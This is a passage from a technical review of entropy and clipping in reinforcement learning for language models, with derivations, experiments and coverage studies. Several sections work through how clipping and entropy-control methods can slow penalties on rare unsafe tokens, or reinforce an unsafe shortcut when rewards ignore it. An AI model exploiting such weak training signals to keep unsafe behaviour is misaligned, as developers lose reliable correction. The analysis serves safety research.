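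The theorem relies on the same simplifications as the covariance rule, plus another, because the formula doesn't guarantee that the tokens past the bounds are rare. Park and colleagues prove that they are rare only for a policy updated once from one sampled token, when that token was the most likely one and already held nearly all the probability. They call this the *heavy-head* assumption. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their conditions require the top token to hold at least about 98.7% of the probability, even if the learning rate is tiny.

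Language models meet that condition at many positions, but not all. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the top token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Across five question sets, the share of such positions was 76% to 86% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 50% to 70% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both before any RLVR. The proof therefore does not cover a substantial share of positions, including those where the policy spreads its probability over several plausible continuations.

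Two experiments help fill the gap. In one, Park and colleagues tested the theorem on a real network with its usual optimiser, AdamW. They made one update, copied the complete state of the training run four times, and made a second update from each copy with neither bound, only the lower, only the upper, or both. Turning on the lower bound raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats, and turning on the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015 nats. Both changes are in the direction expected from the theorem, and the larger effect of the upper bound explains why equal bounds lower entropy overall.

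The other experiment used a model with random initial parameters, whose next-token probabilities are nearly uniform. Clipping had no consistent effect on this model, and entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats over 30 passes through the data. Clipping's effect depends on the concentrated distributions that pretraining produces.

### Random rewards

Ordinary rewards make the effect of clipping hard to separate from the effect of learning, so Park and colleagues also trained models with each response's reward set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. Advantages then had no relation to token probabilities, and the covariance term averaged zero. Any steady trend in entropy had to come from clipping or from effects too small for the formula to include.

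Entropy fell when both clipping bounds were 0.2. Loosening the upper bound raised entropy, and loosening the lower bound reduced it further. Entropy also fell with equal bounds in small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and with three other ways of drawing the random rewards.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Under random rewards, the model's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The paper also calculates the small effects that the first-order formula leaves out. For a choice between two tokens, random rewards without clipping raise entropy if the likelier token has more than 82.4% of the probability, and lower it otherwise. Random rewards would therefore slowly spread out a concentrated policy if clipping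 did not prevent it.

But dropping clipping altogether is risky. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without it, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply around step 150 as the gradients exploded.

The random-reward result shows that a policy can become narrower even when the rewards contain no information, so any kind of rare branch can lose probability without ever scoring worse than the alternatives. A developer who sees an unsafe behaviour become less frequent therefore can't conclude that the reward rule discouraged it.

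### Mathematics training

With real rewards, learning and clipping both affect entropy. Under random rewards, removing only the upper clipping bound made entropy rise. When Park and colleagues did the same with a correctness reward, entropy still fell, though less than with both bounds. Removing only the lower bound made it fall faster.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times under each setting and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

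| Clipping | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper bound | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower bound | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper bound left average accuracy almost unchanged but raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts by 5 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.7 points for the two settings, so with three runs each, the gain is tentative.

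Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison on a different 7-billion-parameter model and five mathematics tests.

| Clipping | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ cut to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
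| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

All four changes moved entropy in the direction the theorem predicts. Clip-higher had by far the largest effect and raised entropy above its starting value of about 0.37 nats. But it doesn't control where entropy ends up, and Jin and colleagues warn that entropy can drift.

Cutting $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ also raised entropy, but both accuracy figures fell. Liu and colleagues found that an $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ of 0.1 gave higher entropy but worse results than 0.2, because training could no longer penalise bad choices strongly. Park and colleagues tested 15 settings, and entropy exploded whenever $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ was 0.1 but never at 0.15. Extra entropy therefore seems less useful when it comes from weaker penalties than when it comes from letting successful rare choices become more likely.

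### How fast a penalty can lower an unsafe token

*DAPO* leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 because a larger value would push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero and shrink the range of responses the policy can sample. A developer would want an unsafe token's probability to fall towards zero, but the clipping rule depends only on the ratio and the sign of the advantage, so it protects rare unsafe tokens as much as rare useful ones.

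The cost of that protection follows from the rule by a short derivation, which no one has measured in a real run. Suppose a policy chooses an unsafe token with a probability of 0.01, and a batch contains rollouts that do so and score badly. With $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$, those rollouts stop pushing the token down once it has lost 20% of its probability, which leaves it at 0.008. The next batch starts from there. If each penalised batch takes the token exactly to the bound, the number $n$ of such batches needed to reach 0.0001 satisfies

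$$0.01 \times 0.8^n = 0.0001, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.8} \approx 20.6$$

The fall therefore takes about 21 penalised batches. It would take about 44 with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.1, and about 14 at 0.28. Tightening the lower bound to raise entropy also slows safety penalties, whereas raising the upper bound does not.

A batch can penalize the token only if the token appears in it, and this happens less often as each penalty lowers the token's probability. Suppose every batch has 512 rollouts, all of which reach the point where the unsafe token is possible. The first ten penalties would then take about 13 batches on average, while all 21 would take about 96, including about 17 for the last one. If only a few prompts lead to that point, the penalties would take far longer.

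The probability of a harmful branch may fall faster than that of any single token in it, because a penalty applies to the whole rollout. If a branch depends on two separate unlikely tokens and each loses 20% of its probability per penalised batch, the branch loses 36%, and the same hundredfold fall takes about 10 batches.

The 20% figure isn't a strict limit on how far a token's probability can move either. Clipping removes a token's own gradient only after its ratio crosses the bound, so a large step can overshoot, and with one update per batch the bound never applies. Even after the gradient is removed, the probability can keep moving because of momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, and because updates from other tokens change the same parameters. Wang and colleagues proved that a ratio already past its bound moves further out if the overall update points in the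 same direction as the token's own unclipped update. In tests on control tasks, done before the method was used on language models, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, and on almost every task some ratios exceeded 4, against an upper bound of 1.2.

Many penalties are also too small to reach the lower clipping bound. According to Chen and colleagues, clipping usually affects under 1% of tokens in GRPO. If each penalty lowers an unsafe token's probability by only 5%, a hundredfold fall takes about 90 penalised batches, and the lower bound has no effect.

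Asymmetric bounds matter most when the reward doesn't depend on the unsafe act. Suppose an agent is graded only on its final answer, and rollouts containing an unsafe shortcut are rewarded in half the batches where they appear and penalised in the other half. If each batch moves the shortcut's token to the relevant bound, one reward and one penalty multiply its probability by $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ under equal bounds. The factor is $1.28 \times 0.8 = 1.024$ under the *DAPO* settings, and 1.12 with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.4$. After ten rewards and ten penalties, the token's probability would fall by about a third under equal bounds, rise by about 27% under the *DAPO* settings, and roughly triple with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.4$.

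## Other ways to control entropy, and whether entropy is the right target

Clip-higher raises entropy but doesn't control the level it reaches, and clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per batch. Researchers have therefore developed more direct methods, some of which add entropy to the training objective, while others restrain or reweight the tokens that change it most. These methods can usually hold entropy near a chosen level, but the evidence that higher entropy makes a better model is mixed.

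### Entropy bonuses

The oldest method adds entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reward an extra nat of entropy is worth. Entropy bonuses work well in robotics and games, but Cui and colleagues found them hard to tune for language models. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed entropy, 0.01 made it explode, and 0.005 held it steady without improving accuracy. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

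*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* attributes the problem with the entropy bonus to the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the bonus pushes the policy towards equal probabilities, even though only a few tokens make sense at most points in a response. This push helps the policy try neglected moves in a game with a few hundred possible moves, but most of the neglected options in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens are nonsense.

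Suppose a policy gives two sensible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. Moving one percentage point from the first token to the second raises entropy by 0.021 nats. Spreading that point evenly over 100,000 nonsensical tokens instead raises it by 0.170 nats, about eight times as much. With a 1% chance of nonsense at each position, a 500-token response would contain about five nonsensical tokens.

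The paper derives a limit on how far a trained policy's reward can fall below the best possible reward. With an entropy bonus, this limit includes an added term that grows with response length and vocabulary size and shrinks as the number of optimal responses rises. In a simulated task with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

The paper's remedy, AEnt, calculates the bonus only over the set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ of more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one:

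$$\tilde{\mathcal{H}}(s) = -\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \tilde\pi(a \mid s) \log \tilde\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)}$$

AEnt also adjusts the coefficient during training. In one experiment, it raised $\lambda$ when this clamped entropy fell below 0.15 nats and lowered $\lambda$ when it exceeded 0.24 nats. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.2% for an ordinary entropy bonus and 45.0% for GRPO. A second model averaged 64.4% with AEnt, 62.5% with the ordinary bonus and 61.6% with GRPO.

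But the clamp was mild. It dropped the least likely third of the vocabulary, which would leave 100,000 tokens in the calculation for a vocabulary of 150,000. In a separate comparison, adjusting the coefficient made little difference to accuracy, but it stopped entropy from growing out of control and prevented long, repetitive responses.

An ordinary entropy bonus can also reduce the number of problems a model solves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus coefficient of 0.01. Entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps. The model's pass@32 on a 2024 competition was 50.1%, against 59.8% for GRPO, although the model trained with the bonus had higher average accuracy over six tests. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the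 reported pass@16 for the bonus is lower than its pass@8, which can't happen if both are calculated from the same set of samples.

### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Since a small number of tokens account for much of the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues tried restraining only those. Their two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both begin by scoring every token in a batch:

$$C_i = \left(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \bar{A}\right)$$

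The bars mark averages over the batch. The average of $C_i$ over all tokens is the covariance between log-probability and advantage.

- *Clip-Cov* finds the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random, and leaves those out of the update. The number it picks equals 0.02% of the batch.
- *KL-Cov* ranks all tokens by score and takes the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It then adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from the values they had when the policy wrote the rollouts.

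In a batch of a million tokens, Clip-Cov would drop 200 tokens and KL-Cov would restrain either 2,000 or 200. Cui and colleagues compared average accuracy on seven math tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. Clip-higher helped early on, but training became unstable and accuracy later declined. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more useful alternatives to find.

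A token can score highly if it was common and rewarded or rare and penalised, but the thresholds mostly select the rare, penalised ones. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so if the batch average is −0.3, no token can be more than 0.3 above it. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight rollouts per prompt, the largest possible advantage is about 2.65. A rewarded common token therefore scores at most about 0.8, below Clip-Cov's threshold of 1. A penalised token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −1 scores about 4.3.

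Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this calculation. In nine trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in incorrect responses, but only 5% to 13% in correct ones.

These methods therefore tend to limit how far a direct penalty lowers the probability of a rare unsafe token. Clip-Cov drops only a small random share of the eligible tokens from the update, so most penalties would still take effect. KL-Cov always restrains the highest-scoring tokens, so it would slow the strongest penalties on rare tokens more consistently. No one has measured either effect on unsafe behaviour.

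### Reweighting rewards and penalties

In Positive-Advantage Reweighting, Jin and colleagues multiply the loss of every positive-advantage token by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which weakens rewards and leaves penalties unchanged. This controls entropy because rewards tend to narrow the policy and penalties tend to spread it out. In their most accurate version, $w$ starts at zero, so at first the model learns only from penalties. At each step, $w$ rises by 0.05 if entropy is at least 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 otherwise.

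The trained model's entropy ended at 0.187 nats, close to the target. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.7%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, and its pass@64 was 73.2%, compared with 71.3%. But its accuracy on coding problems, which were not in the training data, was 6.9%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO. Pass@64 on those problems barely differed, so the model could still solve about as many of them, but less reliably.

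STARE, a method from June 2026, is more selective about which rewards it changes. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, calculate how a single drawn token affects entropy. If the token has probability $p$ and advantage $A$, a small update of size $\eta$ changes entropy by $-\eta A\,\Phi(p)$, where

$$\Phi(p) = p\left(\ln p + \mathcal{H}\right) - \sum_a \pi(a)^2\left(\ln \pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\right)$$

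For three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the values of $\Phi$ are +0.141, −0.332 and −0.321. Rewarding the common token lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it by more than twice as much. The policy draws the common token far more often, though, and the average effect works out at zero:

$$0.7(0.141) + 0.2(-0.332) + 0.1(-0.321) \approx 0$$

Luo and colleagues prove that this average is always zero. Entropy therefore falls only because common tokens tend to have better advantages. The resulting imbalance is small, so a small change in the weights can reverse it, and one step of STARE uses this fact.

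1. Among the tokens with positive advantage, the program selects the 10% with the lowest probabilities.
2. If the batch's average entropy is below the target of 0.3 nats, it multiplies the weight of those tokens by 1.1.
3. If entropy is at or above the target, it makes an ordinary GRPO update.

The check against the target keeps entropy from overshooting it. Without the check, a weight of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, a weight of 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and a weight of 2 made it diverge. With the check, every weight tested from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

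Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 5,000 steps. With an improved version of GRPO, entropy approached zero over the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy on competition problems then stopped rising. With STARE, accuracy kept rising until the end of the run. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 54.4% with STARE and 49.1% without it. For a model that used tools to solve mathematics problems, the average was 59.4% with STARE and 53.9% without it.

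The tokens that STARE amplifies include words such as "but" and "instead", which often begin a correction. STARE selects tokens only by rarity and reward, so if a response includes a rare unsafe step and still reaches the correct answer, it can strengthen the reward for that step. A two-sided version also multiplies the weight of the rarest penalised tokens by 0.9, which weakens direct penalties on rare unsafe tokens.

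Xu and colleagues balance the two kinds of update more forcefully. Their program predicts how each token's update will affect entropy, then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1 + c$ and those that lower it by $1 - c$, with $c$ chosen so that the predicted changes cancel. If the predicted decreases total 3 units and the increases total 1, $c$ is 0.5 and each side comes to 1.5 units. This method averaged 52.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% for the same training without balancing. Penalising a rare token lowers entropy, so in this example the program would halve any direct penalty on a rare unsafe token.

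### Steering entropy along a curve

A policy may benefit from more variety early in training, when it is still searching for solutions, than at the end, when it needs to answer reliably. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, change the clipping bounds during training so that entropy follows a planned curve. Each bound also depends on the token's current probability $p$, for example through $\varepsilon(p) = \alpha p + \beta$ with a negative $\alpha$, which gives rare tokens wider bounds than common ones. As with fixed bounds, loosening the upper bound for rare tokens raises entropy, and loosening their lower bound reduces it.

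One schedule raises entropy and then lowers it. Another lets entropy fall, raises it before it collapses, and lowers it at the end. A third makes entropy oscillate between a fixed floor, set at 20% of the starting entropy, and a ceiling that falls linearly from the starting entropy to the floor. If training starts at 0.5 nats, the floor is 0.1 nats and the ceiling halfway through is 0.3 nats. When entropy reaches the floor, the program loosens the upper bound until entropy passes the ceiling. It then loosens the lower bound until entropy reaches the floor again. Chen and colleagues report that the schedules reduced collapse and improved results on several tests.

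These schedules could affect rare unsafe tokens differently from the methods above, because a loose lower bound lets each batch reduce a penalised rare token's probability further than ordinary clipping allows. A schedule that first raises entropy and then loosens the lower bound might therefore make unsafe branches appear early in training and then suppress them faster. This would work only if the branches still appeared in rollouts during the second phase, and no experiment has tested it.

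### Whether more entropy makes a better model

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that a model with more entropy will learn more. Yu and colleagues tested this by training 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with six methods, using the same 8,000 problems and sampling settings. At both sizes, the methods' ranking by accuracy differed from their ranking by entropy.

They also measured how many different ways of solving a problem each model kept. They filtered out correct answers with faulty reasoning, grouped the remaining responses by method, and calculated an effective number of methods by raising $e$ to the entropy of the groups. The last column below gives that number as a percentage of its value before training. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and EP-GRPO and GTPO are two more variants of GRPO.

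| 7-billion-parameter model | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 pass@64 | Solution methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500, within a point of GRPO's score. Among the smaller models, the one trained with Clip-Cov had the best average over five tests and one of the lowest final entropies.

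On the larger model, Clip-Cov's MATH500 accuracy was 60.8% at step 3,600, but 400 steps later it had dropped to 0.2%, and it never recovered. (The paper's results table lists 72.8% for step 3,600.) Responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Since almost every rollout failed, most groups had no differences in reward to learn from and Clip-Cov had few tokens to restrain, so little in the training process could correct the policy. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so we can't tell how often this happens.

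Other experiments also show no simple benefit from entropy. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between accuracy and the entropy they set, even though their methods beat GRPO. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, one method ended at 0.017 nats and averaged 45.5% on mathematics, while entropy-guided reweighting ended with eleven times as much entropy (0.187 nats) and averaged 45.7%.

Xu and colleagues found that GRPO with one update per batch averaged 50.1% after its entropy had collapsed, while clip-higher, which kept entropy up, averaged 49.8%. The collapsed run also had a higher pass@32 on the 2024 competition, at 61.3% compared with 57.7%. The two runs used different learning rates and numbers of updates, so these differences can't be attributed to entropy alone.

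Defenders of entropy control can reply that entropy determines how long a model can keep improving and how many kinds of solution it can find, so average accuracy after a short run is the wrong test. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proves, for a simplified policy, that the size of the policy gradient can't exceed twice the policy's entropy, so the policy stops learning when its entropy reaches zero. In the 5,000-step STARE run, the advantage over GRPO kept growing after GRPO's entropy had collapsed, and a shorter run would have missed much of it.

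Yu and colleagues' results partly support this reply. GTPO, the method with almost no entropy, had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest solution methods at both model sizes. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five of their mathematics tests, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.59.

This is a good reason to keep entropy above zero, but a weaker reason to raise it further. The limit on the gradient depends on the entropy of the whole response. At 0.018 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has 18 nats, and the limit of 36 is too loose to explain why training would stall. STARE also changes which tokens the model learns from, so its gains may not come from entropy itself. When Luo and colleagues removed the target, entropy settled too high and training suffered. Yu and colleagues recommend tracking what kind of variety training removes, not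 just total entropy.

None of these papers measured a safety outcome, so they provide no data on whether controlling entropy changes how often a model writes harmful text or takes an action without permission. They tested models on mathematics, and a few added coding, science questions or instruction following. Even the tool-using models in the STARE experiments only solved mathematics problems.

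## Which solutions a trained model can still reach

Most evidence on what happens to rare branches comes from mathematics, coding and puzzles, where an automatic check can recognise even a rare correct solution. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts before training, researchers can sample the trained model thousands of times to see whether the solution still appears. Trained models usually solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but often solve slightly fewer when given thousands.

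### Support, coverage and entropy

The *support* of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Training can't change the support, because a softmax never reaches zero, so saying that a model has "lost" a solution only means something for a stated number of samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, define *empirical support* as the set of questions on which a model produces at least one verified success in $n$ samples. A question on which each sample succeeds with probability $1/n$ is included about 63% of the time. If the same model is tested twice, it has a 23% chance of solving such a question only in the first test and the same chance of solving it only in the second. Chance therefore produces apparent losses and gains even when nothing has changed, but in equal numbers on average, so only an imbalance is evidence that training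 narrowed or widened coverage.

The result also depends on the sampling settings. Most of the studies below sample at a temperature of about 0.6 with a *top-p* cut-off of about 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens once the others hold 95% of the probability. If a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, applying the temperature first, as is usual, changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. The cut-off then drops the second token, so it can never be sampled. Some solutions that these studies count as lost may therefore depend on a token that the policy still gives a probability of several percent.

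A model's answers can also become less varied while its token entropy rises. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time, using clip-higher and other measures against entropy collapse. Its average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of its final answers, calculated from 32 responses per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Keeping token entropy up therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps reaching the same range of answers.

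### The crossover

The debate over coverage began in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the pass@k of base models and their RLVR-trained versions for many values of $k$. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

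A made-up test with two problems shows how such a crossover can happen. Suppose training raises the success rate on the easier problem from 20% to 90% per attempt, and lowers it on the harder one from 1% to 0.01%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model solves the harder problem 92% of the time and the trained model only 2.5% of the time, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

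A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took the 25 hardest questions that each model solved in a set of school mathematics problems and read the responses with correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model to 23. The crossover also appeared in coding, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

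Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But its average success rate on them was 23.5% per sample, so these solutions were not rare before training.

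*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes more narrowly that a crossover shows that training moved probability among problems, but does not establish an absolute ceiling. The made-up test above fits this reading, because the trained model got much better at one problem and much worse at another. Neither change shows what a different training run could have achieved.

### What trained models keep and lose

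Averages can hide which questions a model has gained or lost, so the latest version of *The Invisible Leash?* compares base and trained models question by question. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with thousands of samples per question, the trained models kept about 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could solve. Newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes. In every comparison, the trained model lost more questions than it gained. The second version of ProRL lost 175 and gained 48, whereas chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers.

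On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. Here, training made correct solutions much easier to get without putting any question out of reach. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL's score rose only from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the base model's rose from 4% to 40%.

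The number of lost problems also grew as training continued. Wu and colleagues trained a different 1.5-billion-parameter model with the DAPO recipe and sampled it 256 times per problem on a set of olympiad problems. At step 30 it had lost 22 problems and gained 13. By step 300 it had lost 61 and gained 5.

Supervised fine-tuning kept more solutions within reach than reinforcement learning on the same data. When both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning method DAPO solved 41% of the Minerva problems in one attempt, compared with 36% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per problem, DAPO solved 55% and supervised fine-tuning solved 67%. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model complete solutions to imitate, while reinforcement learning can only reward the ones the model finds.

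*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports much more even gains and losses on physics problems, using eight samples per problem. The trained models solved 83% of the problems their base models solved, and the base models solved 85% of those the trained models solved. In 5,400 comparisons, only the trained model succeeded 392 times, and only the base model succeeded 457 times. In two thirds of these cases, the model that failed had at least one unfinished response, so some of the apparent losses came from reaching the length limit. With 24 more samples per problem, the trained models solved 23% of the problems that their base models had got wrong in all eight samples, and the base models solved 27% of those that the trained models had got wrong.

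### How a rewarded solution can disappear

A correct solution earns a reward whenever training samples it, so it isn't obvious why training would make it rarer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that exact optimisation of a single problem would do the opposite. If a share $w$ of the base model's responses is correct, and training could use the true expected reward with a penalty for drifting from the base model, the share would become

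$$\frac{w\,e^{\beta}}{w\,e^{\beta} + 1 - w}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model. With $w = 1\%$ and $e^\beta = 100$, the correct share rises to 50%.

Real training uses small groups of rollouts. A solution with a probability of 1% is absent from 92% of groups of eight. A group in which every rollout fails gives no direct signal on that problem. But updates on other problems still change the shared parameters and may make the solution too rare to sample before training has rewarded it often enough.

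This explanation predicts that most losses will occur on *boundary* problems, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a good chance of solving in 256 attempts. Zhou tested the prediction with a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,000 problems. Ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems over three runs. The average fell to 91 when training held the policy close to the base model on every problem where eight base samples had all failed. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists only 201 losses across all problems.

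Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured how updates on one problem affect another. Suppose training updates the policy on response $y$ to problem $x$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

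The dot product compares the parameter changes that would make each response more likely. If it is negative, rewarding $y$ makes $y'$ less likely, even if $y'$ is also correct. Nguyen and colleagues call this *negative interference*.

Researchers sampled solutions from the base model before training and tracked how each update changed the probabilities of the correct ones. The updates lowered these probabilities, and this interference grew stronger during training. Average accuracy kept rising, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Most of the rewarded rollouts came from problems that the base model already often solved, so these problems dominated the updates at the expense of the others.

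### Where in a solution the narrowing happens

A solution can become rare because the model no longer starts it or can no longer finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, August 2026) separated these possibilities using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, including the ones a model never writes.

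They grouped solutions by *entrance*, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through entrance $b$ is then

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid b)$$

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model trained with proximal policy optimization and tested on 150 puzzles that were not in the training data. The last column of the table below gives the average share of each puzzle's solutions that the model found in 320 attempts.

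| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage more than tripled in the first 50 steps, partly because the base model rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. It then fell by two thirds, while accuracy on one attempt rose more than fivefold. Coverage still ended slightly above the base model's, so whether training widened or narrowed it depends on whether the comparison starts from the base model or from step 50.

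Most of the narrowing happened at the entrance, the part of a solution up to the first operation. Between steps 25 and 275, the probability of a valid solution's tokens fell by a factor of about 90 per token in the entrance, but by only about a quarter per token after it. In 320 attempts at step 275, the model never used 28 of the entrances it had used at step 50. When Zhou and Li wrote those entrances for it, the model reached a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model, a difference within the margin of error.

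Training suppressed these solutions without removing them, but only some changes brought them back. In a test on 100 of the puzzles, raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.7%, and a prompt asking for a different method increased it to 12.5%. Blending some of the model's later layers with their step-50 versions raised it to 15.2%.

The final model also failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable entrance into its failed attempts, it found a valid solution 18% of the time. Testing the model only with repeated sampling and a higher temperature would have wrongly suggested that training had removed those solutions.

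The pattern held in a separate GRPO run, where coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%, and partly held on ordinary mathematics. When the researchers supplied first calculations that the base model had used and the trained model had dropped, the trained model reached a correct answer 85% of the time on school problems and 71% on competition problems.

Training doesn't always narrow the range of solutions a model produces. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before RLVR. Over these stages, its accuracy rose from 45% to 61%, while the entropy of its first calculation barely changed. The narrowing in the Countdown run may have been unusually severe because the run used only one rollout per puzzle and no penalty for drifting from the base model.

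### When training loses rare strategies and when it amplifies them

A rare strategy can vanish when groups of rollouts are small. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) proved that a strategy can also disappear even if training calculates every update exactly. In their simplified model, the policy first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then writes an answer.

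For a test problem $x$, let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the strategies that work. Let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be the strategies with the most support from the training problems, where a strategy gets support from each training problem on which it works, in proportion to that problem's similarity to $x$. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with a very small penalty for drifting from the base model, the trained policy ends up using only strategies in $\mathcal{S}(x)$ and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. If a working strategy always leads to a correct answer, the trained policy's success rate is

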